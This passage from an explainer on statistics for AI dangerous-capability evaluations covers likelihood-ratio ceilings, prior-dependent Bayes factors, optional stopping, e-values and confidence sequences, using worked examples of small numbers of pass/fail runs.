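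Suppose evaluators run a model ten times on each of 20 tasks. It fails every run on 12 tasks, succeeds once on 6 and succeeds twice on 2. That makes 10 successes in 200 runs, the number expected at a 5% success rate. The product of the 20 maximum likelihood ratios is nevertheless about 27,000 to 1 against a 5% rate. Even if the evaluators consider only alternative rates above 5%, the product is 57. A maximum likelihood ratio is never below 1, so results that agree with a 5% rate can't offset those that don't. If the evaluators had chosen 20% as the alternative beforehand, the product would have overwhelmingly favoured 5%.

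### Ceilings calculated from p-values

In large samples, a reader can calculate the maximum likelihood ratio from a p-value alone. When an estimate follows a normal distribution and lies z standard errors from the null value, the likelihood at the null value is exp(−z²/2) times the peak likelihood, so the maximum likelihood ratio is exp(z²/2). A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96 and a ratio of only 6.8.

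Berger and Sellke thought even this maximum was too generous, because it allows the prior least favorable to the null. They calculated how far it falls under more reasonable restrictions, such as requiring the prior to be symmetric around the null value or, more strictly, both symmetric and normal. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (2001), offered a simpler formula, 1/(−e p ln p), which needs only the p-value and applies when it is below about 0.37. The table shows the highest ratio against the null that each method allows.

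| Alternatives allowed | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prior: exp(z²/2) | 6.8 | 27.6 | 51.4 |
| Symmetric priors | 3.4 | 13.8 | 25.7 |
| Normal priors centred on the null | 2.1 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| Sellke, Bayarri and Berger's formula | 2.5 | 8.0 | 13.9 |

The first three rows are for two-sided p-values. With one-sided p-values, exp(z²/2) is only 3.9, 15.0 and 27.6 (Kager and Meester, 2024, *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*). In a safety report, a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence against a point null. If the null and the alternative began with even odds, the null still has a probability of at least 13% under any prior, and at least 23% under a symmetric one.

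Like the p-values they come from, all these ceilings take no account of the sample size. Kager and Meester imagine a researcher who tosses a coin 100 billion times and finds the number of heads almost five standard deviations from the expected half. The best normal prior gives a ratio of 2,897 against a fair coin, while a uniform prior gives 0.92, which slightly favours a fair coin. The best normal prior gives such a high ratio because it concentrates on values extremely close to 50%, which few people would have singled out beforehand.

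### Why the formulas fail with ten runs

The normal approximation, exp(z²/2), is unusable in example A. The observed rate of 30% is 3.63 standard errors above the null rate of 5%, so the approximation gives about 720, while the exact maximum is 25.5. In example B, the approximation underestimates the maximum. Zero successes are 1.05 standard errors below the null rate of 10%, which gives 1.7, while the exact maximum is 2.9.

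Kager and Meester calculated how many trials guarantee that the approximation is close. For a result 1.96 standard deviations below a null rate of 10%, their formula guarantees a maximum no higher than 7.5 only once there are 1,527 trials. At a null rate of 50%, 23 trials are enough. Dangerous-capability evaluations often have low thresholds and few runs, the combination for which the approximation is worst.

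The formula of Sellke and colleagues fails for a different reason. It is another maximum likelihood ratio, calculated from the p-value instead of the original data. If the null is true and the data are continuous, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so p has a constant density of 1. If the alternative is true, small p-values should be more common. The derivation represents this with the density ξ × p^(ξ − 1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and smaller values put more of the probability near p = 0. Because the null density is 1, this expression is also the likelihood ratio. It is highest at ξ = −1/ln p, where it equals the formula, 1/(−e p ln p).

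With ten runs, the p-value can take only eleven values, so it does not have a constant density under the null. In example A, the formula gives 7.2 for the exact p-value of 0.0115. A uniform prior gives a Bayes factor of 8.7, so 7.2 can't be an upper limit on the evidence. For the mid-p value of 0.0063, the formula gives 11.6. That is above 8.7, but it isn't a guaranteed limit either, because a prior concentrated near 30% can give a Bayes factor as high as 25.5. Anyone who has the counts should calculate the exact maximum instead of using the formula.

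The formula doesn't give a valid e-value even for continuous data. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, describe it as overoptimistic, because it uses the ξ that gives the largest result for the observed p-value. Averaging over all ξ from 0 to 1 gives a valid e-value, including with the exact p-values from small samples. In example A, this average is 4.1.

### What a ceiling can establish

The maximum likelihood ratio is useful as an upper limit on the evidence against the null. It compares the null with the rival hypothesis that best fits the data, so if the ratio is only slightly above 1, no rival fits much better than the null. This conclusion doesn't depend on priors.

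In Example B, ten failures have a probability of about 0.35 at the null success rate of 10% and 1 at the best-fitting rate of zero. The maximum likelihood ratio is therefore 2.9, and no prior over lower success rates can make the evidence against a 10% rate stronger than that. A developer who calls this result strong evidence for the absence claim is wrong under any such prior. Two successes in ten runs are also weak evidence against a 5% rate, with a maximum likelihood ratio of about 4.

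A large maximum, by contrast, does not show that the evidence is strong. Berger and Sellke make this point about their own bounds, and *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) also says that the meaning of a large upper bound is less clear. The maximum of 25.5 in example A is compatible with strong evidence, but also with the more modest 8.7 that a uniform prior gives.

An experiment with 33 students shows how far the maximum likelihood ratio can exceed a realistic figure. Yanai and Lercher asked the students to analyse a data set whose scatterplot showed a gorilla. Of the 19 students who had specific hypotheses to test, 14 missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 who had none (p = 0.034). The maximum likelihood ratio, which compares the best-fitting separate rates for the two groups with the best-fitting shared rate, is about 11. Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the data in Bayesian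 Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* and found a Bayes factor of 5.9 with a default one-sided prior. The Bayes factor exceeded 10 only with a narrow prior placed close to the best-fitting effect, and realistic priors generally gave less than 6. The maximum would overstate the evidence similarly in an uplift trial that compares two groups of this size.

### Separating the fitting from the testing

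An evaluator who has no rival rate in mind can estimate one from the data, as long as they test it on different runs. The simplest way is to estimate the success rate from half of the runs and calculate the likelihood ratio on the other half. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the second half, the ratio again averages 1 under the null.

With ten runs, the result depends heavily on the split. Suppose the first five runs in example A contained one success and the last five contained two. The estimate from the first half would be 20%, and the ratio on the second half would be 4² × 0.842³, or 9.6. If the halves were swapped, the estimate would be 40% and the ratio only 1.3. If all three successes were in the second half, the estimate would be zero, and so would the ratio.

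Averaging removes this dependence on luck. Vovk and Wang show that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, even if they all come from the same data. The average over all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two halves is 4.5.

A less wasteful method updates the estimate before every run, using only the earlier runs. For example, the evaluator can estimate the success rate as (successes + 1)/(runs + 2), which starts at 1/2. If the first run fails, its ratio is 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 and the estimate falls to 1/3. If the second run then succeeds, its ratio is 0.333/0.05 = 6.7 and the estimate rises to 1/2. The final measure is the product of the ten ratios.

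Each ratio is fair when the evaluator calculates it. If the current estimate is q, the average of the next ratio under the null is:

0.05 × (q/0.05) + 0.95 × ((1 − q)/0.95) = q + (1 − q) = 1

In example A the product is 8.7, whatever the order of the successes and failures. It equals the Bayes factor from the uniform prior, because that prior gives the same rule for predicting each new run. Since the average stays at 1 after every run, the running product is also an e-process, which remains valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop.

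Both methods are forms of universal inference, which Chugg and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Wasserman and colleagues. Universal inference also works when the null hypothesis is a range of rates, such as "θ is 5% or less". The evaluator still uses other or earlier runs to set the rival's probability, but divides it by the likelihood at whichever null rate best fits the runs under test. If the null hypothesis is true, the true rate can't fit those runs better than the best-fitting null rate does, so the ratio is never larger than the ratio against the true rate, and its average remains at most 1. When all ten runs in example A are under test, the best-fitting null rate is 5%, and the sequential result is again 8.7.

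This safety can reduce sensitivity. Chugg and colleagues note that when the null covers a range of rates and the rival is a single fixed rate, another e-value is always at least as large as the one from universal inference and sometimes larger. The evaluator also has to choose a method before testing. For example A, the valid methods above give e-values of 4.1, 4.5, 5.5, 6.0 and 8.7, and reporting whichever turned out highest would overstate the evidence again.

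## Bayes factors and the priors they depend on

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by averaging the likelihood over all the success rates each hypothesis allows, rather than choosing the best-fitting rate after the fact. The evaluator has to decide beforehand how much weight each rate gets, and with ten runs that decision can affect the Bayes factor as much as the results do.

### Averaging the likelihood

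The weights form a prior, a probability distribution over success rates. For each hypothesis H, the evaluator multiplies the likelihood at every rate by the prior weight of that rate and adds up the products. The Bayes factor is one of these averages divided by the other:

P(data given H) = ∫ L(θ) π(θ given H) dθ

Bayes factor = P(data given H₁) / P(data given H₀)

A point null allows only one rate, so its likelihood needs no averaging. If both hypotheses fix a single rate, the Bayes factor is an ordinary likelihood ratio. Kass and Raftery (1995) point out in *Bayes Factors* that the average likelihood is also the probability one would have calculated for the results before seeing them. A Bayes factor of 10 therefore means that one hypothesis predicted the results ten times as well as the other.

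The Bayes factor is the number by which readers multiply their prior odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Many statisticians consider the Bayes factor fair to publish because readers can supply their own prior odds. But the published number already depends on the evaluator's prior over success rates, which readers can't remove.

### Example A under different priors

In example A, a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. If its success rate were exactly 5%, the probability of that result would be 0.0105. Under a uniform prior from 0% to 100%, every count from zero to ten successes is equally probable, so three successes have a probability of 1/11, or 0.0909. The Bayes factor is 0.0909/0.0105, or about 8.7. The uniform prior includes rates below 5%, which don't belong in a presence claim. Excluding them raises the factor slightly, to 9.1.

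Other evaluators might expect a narrower range of success rates. A sceptic might think that even a model with the capability would succeed only 5% to 15% of the time. An optimist about the model's abilities might expect it to succeed at least half the time. The table gives the Bayes factor for each view, assuming all rates in the range are equally likely, and the resulting probability that the capability is present for a reader who began with odds of 1 to 10.

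| Success rates expected if the capability is present | Bayes factor against 5% | Probability of presence, from prior odds of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% (sceptical) | 5.9 | 37% |
| 0% to 100% (uniform) | 8.7 | 46% |
| 50% to 100% (optimistic) | 2.0 | 16% |

The optimistic prior gives the weakest evidence of the three. It assumes the model succeeds at least half the time, so three successes in ten has a probability of only 0.021 under it, about twice the probability under the null. A prior from 20% to 40% would give a Bayes factor of 23.5, close to the upper limit of 25.5 set by the maximum likelihood ratio, but few people would have chosen that range without seeing the result.

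The null hypothesis can have a prior too. If "absent" means any rate from 0% to 5%, all equally likely, and "present" means any rate from 5% to 100%, all equally likely, the Bayes factor rises to 34. Rates well below 5% hardly ever produce three successes, so including them makes the result less probable under the null. The ceiling of 25.5 doesn't apply because it limits only the evidence against a rate of exactly 5%.

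### Example B and the meaning of "present"

Absence claims are even more sensitive to the prior. In example B, the model fails all ten runs, and the claim is that its success rate is below 10%. At a rate θ, ten failures have a probability of (1 − θ)¹⁰. If all rates from a to b are equally likely, the average is:

[(1 − a)¹¹ − (1 − b)¹¹] / [11 × (b − a)]

For rates from 0% to 10%, this gives 0.624. The value under the other hypothesis, that the capability is present, depends on how high the success rate might be in that case.

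| Success rates counted as "present" | Average probability of ten failures | Bayes factor for absence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 0.032 | 19.7 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.071 | 8.8 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.207 | 3.0 |

The first row makes ten failures look like impressive evidence of absence, mainly because its prior for "present" includes many success rates that ten failures easily refute. More than three quarters of the range from 10% to 100% lies above 30%, where ten failures in a row are very unlikely. These rates take up most of the prior but contribute only about 6% of the average probability of ten failures, so they pull that average down. The ten runs show that the model doesn't succeed 80% of the time, but such a high rate was probably never suspected. It is harder to tell whether the rate is 8% or 15%, and the factor of 3.0 is a better guide to that.

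The two priors lead to much closer conclusions when a reader takes the prior odds from the same prior as the Bayes factor. Someone who considers all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely gives rates below 10% a probability of only 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the Bayes factor of 19.7 raises the probability of absence to 69%. Someone who considers all rates from 0% to 20% equally likely starts with even odds, and the smaller factor of 3.0 raises the probability slightly higher, to 75%.

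A report is misleading if it combines the larger factor with even prior odds to give a 95% probability of absence. That calculation assumes that, before testing, any rate below 10% is nine times as likely as any rate above it. An evaluator may have grounds for this assumption, but should state it explicitly.

### What counts as strong evidence

Many researchers describe Bayes factors with verbal labels. The best-known scale comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Kass and Raftery merged two of his categories and then proposed their own modified scale.

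| Jeffreys, as condensed | Label | Kass and Raftery | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive | Above 150 | Very strong |

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses another version of the scale, which treats factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. In example B, the factor of 19.7 is "strong" on this scale and on Jeffreys's, but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. The factor of 3.0, from the same ten failures, is near the bottom of every scale.

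Fixed labels for Bayes factors don't account for how the evidence will be used. Kass and Raftery call their categories "a rough descriptive statement about standards of evidence in scientific investigation" and accept that interpretation may depend on context. They cite Evett's argument that forensic evidence alone should be conclusive in a criminal trial only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. The starting odds also matter. A "strong" factor of 20 moves a reader who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 to a probability of only about 2%, while a factor of 3, barely worth mentioning, moves a reader from even odds to 75%. A safety report that replaces the Bayes factor with a label loses this information and hides the prior.

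### Lindley's paradox

Lindley's paradox is that, in large samples, a p-value can be significant while the Bayes factor supports the point null. The three results below all have a one-sided p-value of about 0.012 against a 5% success rate, but their Bayes factors under a uniform prior are very different.

| Result | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8.7 against 5% |
| 11 of 100 | 1.4 against 5% |
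| 550 of 10,000 | 14 in favour of 5% |

In the last row, the result is still 13 times as probable at a rate of 5.5% as at a rate of 5%. But after 10,000 runs, only rates between about 5% and 6% are plausible, and the uniform prior puts about 99% of its weight outside that range. The likelihood averaged over the prior is therefore lower than the likelihood at exactly 5%.

A wider prior makes this worse. Kass and Raftery warn that choosing a very wide prior to seem neutral will force the Bayes factor to favour the point null, an effect they trace to Bartlett (1957). The problem is limited for a uniform prior on the success rate, because the rate can't exceed 100%. But many statistical models describe the rate by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of θ/(1 − θ), which has no limits. In example A, a normal prior on the log-odds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 gives a Bayes factor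 of only 1.8 against 5%. Nearly two thirds of that prior lies on rates below 1% or above 99%. With a standard deviation of 100, the factor is 5.5 in favour of 5%, even though three of the ten runs succeeded.

Critics object to the point null. Comparing one exact rate with a range makes sense if there is some reason to think the exact rate might be true, as there may be for a physical theory that predicts a precise value. Mayo quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage, themselves Bayesians, as saying that a test of a point null is unlikely to be appropriate unless the null deserves special credence from the start. A threshold rate of 5% is a policy choice, and there is no reason for a model's success rate to equal it exactly. Comparing "0% to 5%" with "5% to 100%", each with a uniform prior, avoids this problem. In that comparison, 550 successes in 10,000 runs favour the higher range by nearly 5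 to 1.

### Estimating instead of testing

Evaluators can also use Bayesian methods without a Bayes factor, by estimating the success rate. They start with one continuous prior over all rates and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. With the uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues use for small evaluations, example A gives a 99.8% posterior probability that the rate is above 5%. The Bayes factor of 8.7, which uses the same prior for the alternative, gives only a 90% probability that the null is false when the prior odds are even. The first probability is higher because the continuous prior doesn't set aside half of the probability for a rate of exactly 5%.

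Kass and Raftery consider estimation and testing entirely different problems in Bayesian statistics. The prior's influence fades in estimation as data accumulate, but it persists in testing because the Bayes factor compares likelihoods averaged over the prior.

HiBayES, the framework that Luettgau and colleagues built at AISI partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, takes the estimation approach. It is hierarchical, representing evaluation data as nested levels: repeated attempts at a question, questions within a benchmark, benchmarks within a domain such as coding, and domains within a model's overall performance. Through partial pooling, each estimate also draws on data from related ones, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Estimates based on little data move furthest towards the group average, which reduces the effect of a fluke result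 on a small benchmark.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the framework in three analyses, the first two of which drew on the same data set:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). It placed overall performance midway between the two, whereas an average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning.
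- On four coding and reasoning benchmarks, HiBayES and conventional t-tests agreed that GPT-4o outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two. The HiBayES estimates also made it clear that the gap was smaller on one of these, BoolQ, than on the other, DS-1000.
- Four models attempted GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, usually ten times per task. Most tasks produced either all successes or all failures. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate predicted the results better than one that did not.

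In the GAIA analysis, Luettgau and colleagues also report that more reasoning effort helped some models. Their preferred statistical model predicted the results better than a null model did. But the null model left out task difficulty and separate success rates for each task as well as reasoning effort, so its worse predictions alone don't show that effort was responsible.

Both data sets are large overall, and even GAIA, with ten attempts per task, supplied 11,650 observations. Their size matters because pooling depends on a prior for how much the groups differ. In the first analysis, the prior puts most of its probability on a spread between domains of less than 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points for rates near 50%. The two domains differed by 37 points, and thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. Ten questions per domain would not have been enough, and the estimates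 would have been much closer together. In a safety evaluation, pooling this strong could hide the fact that a model is dangerous in one domain and harmless in the rest.

To the objection that priors are subjective, Luettgau and colleagues reply that stated priors are open to criticism. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which evaluators simulate results from the prior alone and see whether those results look realistic. For small data sets, evaluators could simulate one strong domain among several weak ones, the case that matters most, to test whether the prior allows for it.

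In estimation, too, a lack of data can be mistaken for evidence that two models perform equally. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that they do if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies within the wider one. An interval from very few runs is so wide that it can easily contain another. By this rule, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs performs as well as one that succeeds in 45 of 100.

### Do Bayes factors control false alarms?

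Mayo's complaint about searching through results applies to Bayes factors too, because they don't depend on how often the procedure behind them goes wrong. A Bayes factor can also strongly favour one hypothesis merely because the other fits the data even worse. In example A, the Bayes factor favours "50% to 100%" over "exactly 5%" by 2 to 1, although a rate of 30% fits the data far better than almost any rate in that range.

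Mayo acknowledges a limit on how often evidence is misleading, but only when comparing two exact rates chosen in advance. This is too pessimistic about point nulls, because the work of Chugg and colleagues implies that the limit also holds for them with any prior fixed beforehand. So if a model's success rate is exactly 5%, at most 5% of planned evaluations will produce a Bayes factor of 20 or more against that rate.

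The objection is much stronger when the null is a range, as it is for most absence claims. In example B, the null that an evaluator must not wrongly reject is a rate of 10% or more. A model with a rate of 12% will fail all ten runs 28% of the time. With the widest prior, the evaluator would then report a Bayes factor of 19.7 for absence, which is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale, even though the model is above the threshold. Ten failures are rare only when averaged over the prior, which gives them a probability of 3.2%. That average is of little use to a regulator concerned about a model just above the threshold.

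Many Bayesians answer that error rates depend on results that didn't occur, so they should not affect how we interpret the data we have. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whom Mayo criticises, accept that the sampling plan does not affect a Bayes factor. Cornfield (1966), quoted by Mayo, replies that anyone worried about wrongly rejecting a hypothesis must think it could be true, and should set its prior probability accordingly. This reply works well in example B. An evaluator who thinks a rate of 12% is plausible should give more prior weight to rates near 10%, which lowers the Bayes factor towards 3.0.

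Cornfield's answer moves the problem to the choice of prior, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a favourable one. Cornfield's answer also doesn't address undisclosed searching. Mayo recommends reporting the severity of the claim alongside the Bayes factor. In example B the severity of "below 10%" is only 0.65, which would give readers a reason not to rely on the Bayes factor of 19.7.

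### Reporting a range of Bayes factors

Because no single prior will satisfy every reader, Kass and Raftery recommend calculating the Bayes factor under a range of priors, for instance by halving and doubling the prior's width. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026), a study of how people process sentences, does this by reporting a separate Bayes factor for each of several prior widths. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which ranks AI agents by how well they reproduce findings about human behaviour, varies both the prior's width and the prior odds, and finds that the rankings stay stable when the odds change from 1/3 to 3.

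Earlier evaluations can supply one of the priors. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests using results from an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one, and in its simulations this made rankings of updated models more accurate when there were few trials. The method is riskier when the evaluation is meant to detect a sudden gain in a dangerous capability. Suppose the older version failed all 10 of its runs and the new one succeeds in 3 of 10. A uniform prior gives an average estimate of 33% for the new version, while a prior that also counts the old failures gives 18%. The older results are worth including as one prior among several, but using them assumes that the two versions have similar capabilities, which is what the evaluation is supposed to test.

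An evaluator should choose the priors before the runs begin, explain each one, and include at least one that concentrates on rates just beyond the threshold. In example A, the report could state that three successes in ten runs are 2 to 9 times as probable under the sceptical, uniform and optimistic priors as at a 5% success rate. In example B, it could state that ten failures are 3 to 20 times as probable if the rate is below 10% as if it is above, and that the figure is 3 when the alternative is a rate between 10% and 20%. If a release decision would differ between 3 and 20, the evaluator needs either more runs or a good argument for one of the priors.

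## Evidence that stays valid when testing stops early

The p-value of 0.0115 in example A is correct only if the evaluator decided on ten runs before starting. Evaluators often look at the results so far before deciding whether to run more trials. This practice, called optional stopping, can greatly increase the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test.

### Repeated looks at the results

Suppose an evaluator tests a true null hypothesis at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, stopping as soon as a result is significant. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten tests. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated these rates for normally distributed data in 1969. If the evaluator can keep adding data without limit, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper about experiments that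 compare two versions of a web page.

With few pass/fail runs, the increase in the false-alarm rate depends on the exact counts. If the evaluator in example A recalculates the exact p-value after every run and stops once it is 0.05 or less, the false-alarm rate over ten runs is 8.3%, compared with 1.15% for a single test at the end. Most of the increase comes from the first run, where one success has a p-value of exactly 0.05.

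Absence claims have the same weakness. To show at the 5% significance level that a model's success rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row. If one of the 29 runs succeeds, suppose the evaluator extends the test to 46 runs, where a result with one success is still significant, and after a second success extends it to 61, where a result with two is. Each of these tests, done alone, would wrongly clear a model with a 10% success rate less than 5% of the time, but the combined procedure clears it 9.0% of the time.

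### Stopping rules that nobody wrote down

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand financial price charts, lists some everyday reasons evaluators stop early: the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model, or the interim results seem clear enough. Stopping when the budget runs out does no harm if the timing is unrelated to the results. But someone who has just watched a model take over a network may see little reason to pay for another 15-hour run, and a developer who sees one success among many failures may ask for more runs.

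A p-value can be invalid even if nobody extended the test. Chugg and colleagues imagine a clinical trial with 50 patients whose result is promising but not conclusive. The researchers' boss agrees to pay for 30 more patients, then learns that the p-value is 0.1 and cancels the extension. The researchers ran the trial as planned, but their p-value is still invalid because a somewhat better result would have led to a larger trial. Few evaluators know what they would have done if their results had been different.

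One remedy is to plan the looks at the data in advance and make each test stricter. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that using a 1.07% significance level at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. McPherson wanted researchers to state the number and timing of the looks in the trial protocol. That is difficult for evaluators who don't know when their money or their access to the model will end.

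### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which has no fixed sample size. The evaluator chooses two success rates beforehand, calculates the likelihood ratio between them after every run, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower boundary. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of misses, Wald's boundaries are:

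upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α)

With a null rate of 5% and an alternative rate of 20%, each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.842. If α is 5% and β is 20%, the test stops when the ratio reaches 16 or falls to 0.21. If the first two runs are both successes, the ratio reaches 16 and the test ends in favour of 20%. If the first ten runs are all failures, the ratio falls to 0.18 and the test ends in favour of 5%.

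Wald's boundaries are approximate. An upper boundary of 16 guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 1/16, or 6.25%. An evaluator who wants a guaranteed limit of 5% needs a ratio of 20. Example A is just short of this, at 19.2 after ten runs. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, point out that Wald's test without the lower boundary is a simple case of the modern tests based on e-values. Those tests let the evaluator stop or continue for any reason.

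### Betting against the null

An e-value is the payout from a single $1 bet against the null hypothesis, and an e-process is the bettor's running capital over a series of such bets. In the game that Chugg and colleagues describe, the bettor starts with $1 and stakes everything on each run, so the capital is the product of the payouts per dollar so far. The bettor may use all earlier results to design the next bet, but must place it before seeing how the run ends. A likelihood ratio between two rates chosen in advance is an e-process because each run multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 under the null.

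Because no single bet is favourable under the null, no rule for when to quit can raise the average final capital above $1. It follows that if the null is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Jean Ville proved this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939.

Suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20, or after the last run if that never happens. The average capital on quitting is at most $1. If the capital reached $20 in more than 5% of repetitions, those repetitions alone would bring the average above 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. An evaluator can therefore check the capital after every run and reject the null as soon as the capital reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

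The published figure should be the capital at the moment testing stops. The highest capital along the way can be much larger, but nobody can recognise a peak until later runs have failed to exceed it. Chugg and colleagues also warn that a list of e-values, each valid for its own number of runs, is not necessarily an e-process. For example, someone who recalculated the corrected maximum likelihood ratio after every run and stopped at a high value would overstate the evidence.

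### An absence test, run by run

Suppose the threshold rate is 10%, and the evaluator expects a harmless model to succeed by luck in about 1% of runs. The null hypothesis is that the success rate is at least 10%, and the planning alternative is that it is 1%. Each failure multiplies the evidence for absence by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1.

At a true rate of exactly 10%, the average payout is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The average falls at higher rates, to 0.95 at 15% for example, because successes lose money. The bet is therefore fair or unfavourable at every rate in the null, so the evidence is valid against the whole range.

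Ten failures, as in example B, bring the evidence to 2.6. Twenty bring it to 6.7, 31 to 19.2 and 32 to 21.1. A success at any point divides the evidence by ten, and about 24 more failures are then needed to bring it back to its earlier value.

| Successes | Runs needed for evidence of 20 | Runs needed in a fixed-sample test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 29 |
| 1 | 57 | 46 |
| 2 | 82 | 61 |

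The fixed-sample numbers are valid only if the evaluator picks one row in advance and keeps to it, whereas the sequential test covers all three rows at once. The 29-run test is equivalent to betting on a success rate of exactly zero. Each failure multiplies the capital by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the capital passes 20 after 29 failures, but a single success reduces it to zero. If the evaluator bets on a success rate of 1% instead, a success leaves a tenth of the capital, but each failure adds slightly less, so passing 20 takes three more runs.

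A sequential test is useful because even a harmless model sometimes succeeds. If the true success rate is 1%, the 29-run test clears the model 75% of the time, and when it doesn't, the evaluator can't simply add runs. The sequential test clears the same model 72% of the time by run 32, 91% by run 57 and 97% by run 82. It clears a model with a 10% success rate only 4.6% of the time within 82 runs, about half the 9.0% for the 29-run test extended twice.

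An evaluator whose budget runs out after 25 failures can still publish the evidence collected so far, 10.8. If another team later runs the same test and sees ten more failures, it can multiply 10.8 by the evidence from those ten, 2.6, and report 28. This is valid even if the team ran the second test because of the first result.

### Example A as a running bet

The uniform prior's Bayes factor of 8.7 in example A is also an e-value. Rejecting the 5% rate at the 5% level requires an e-value of at least 20, so an evaluator using this bet can't reject it, although the fixed-sample test does so easily.

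Vovk and Wang show that one divided by an e-value is always a valid p-value, and that no other general conversion gives a smaller one. An e-value of 8.7 therefore gives a p-value of 0.115, ten times the fixed-sample p-value. In exchange, the evaluator may add more runs. A fourth success in any of the next three would raise the e-value above 20, since even 4 successes in 13 runs give 25. The evaluator could also have stopped after two runs if both had succeeded, because the e-value would already have been 133.

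Many Bayes factors for absence claims are not e-values. In example B, a model at the 10% threshold fails all ten runs 35% of the time. The widest prior gives a Bayes factor of 19.7 when that happens, so the Bayes factor averages at least 0.35 × 19.7 = 6.9 for such a model, above the limit of 1 for an e-value. Patra and Jha call the belief that stopping rules never matter to Bayes factors folklore, and say it holds only under certain conditions on the priors and hypotheses. According to Chugg and colleagues, a Bayes factor can still be read as a comparison of predictions if the prior doesn't depend on the stopping plan.

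### Confidence sequences

Optional stopping can invalidate ordinary confidence intervals as well as p-values. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), if an experimenter calculates several fixed-sample intervals as the data come in, the overlap of those intervals isn't guaranteed to contain the true value at the stated rate.

A confidence sequence stays valid when testing stops early. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true success rate. To construct one, the evaluator runs a separate e-process against every possible success rate and keeps the rates whose e-process is still below 20. By Ville's inequality, the e-process for the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

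With bets based on the uniform prior, the interval after 3 successes in 10 runs is 4% to 73%, compared with 7% to 65% for Clopper-Pearson. After no successes in 10 runs, it is 0% to 42%, compared with 0% to 31%. The wider interval for example A includes the 5% threshold, which is consistent with the e-value of 8.7.

Reports that cover several domains need still more runs. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares a single confidence sequence for a weighted average over all task categories with separate sequences for each category. In a simplified case with equally weighted categories, combining the separate sequences widens the interval for the average by a factor of at least the square root of the number of categories, or at least two for four categories. The number of runs needed to reach a conclusion grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories. A developer could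 avoid the extra runs by reporting only the average over cyber, biology and chemistry tasks, but harmless results in two domains could then hide a dangerous result in the third.

### Sequential methods on AI systems

Evaluators often use earlier answers to decide which question to ask next and when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such audits, which often use only 10 to 50 cases. The aim is to find failure modes, meaning groups of questions that make up at least a certain share of all questions and on which the system's accuracy falls below a target. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the equivalent would be a family of tasks on which the success rate exceeds the threshold.

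The method tests two opposing null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, and the auditor's null is that this auditor's search will find one within a set budget. An e-process against the model's null starts with the first question. The one against the auditor's null can start only when the budget is used up, because Zhou and colleagues prove that before then no valid test can pass a system more often than the test's error rate. If the evidence against the auditor's null is stronger than the evidence against the model's null, the system has passed this particular audit. Passing implies that the system has no failure modes only if the auditor would eventually have found any that existed.

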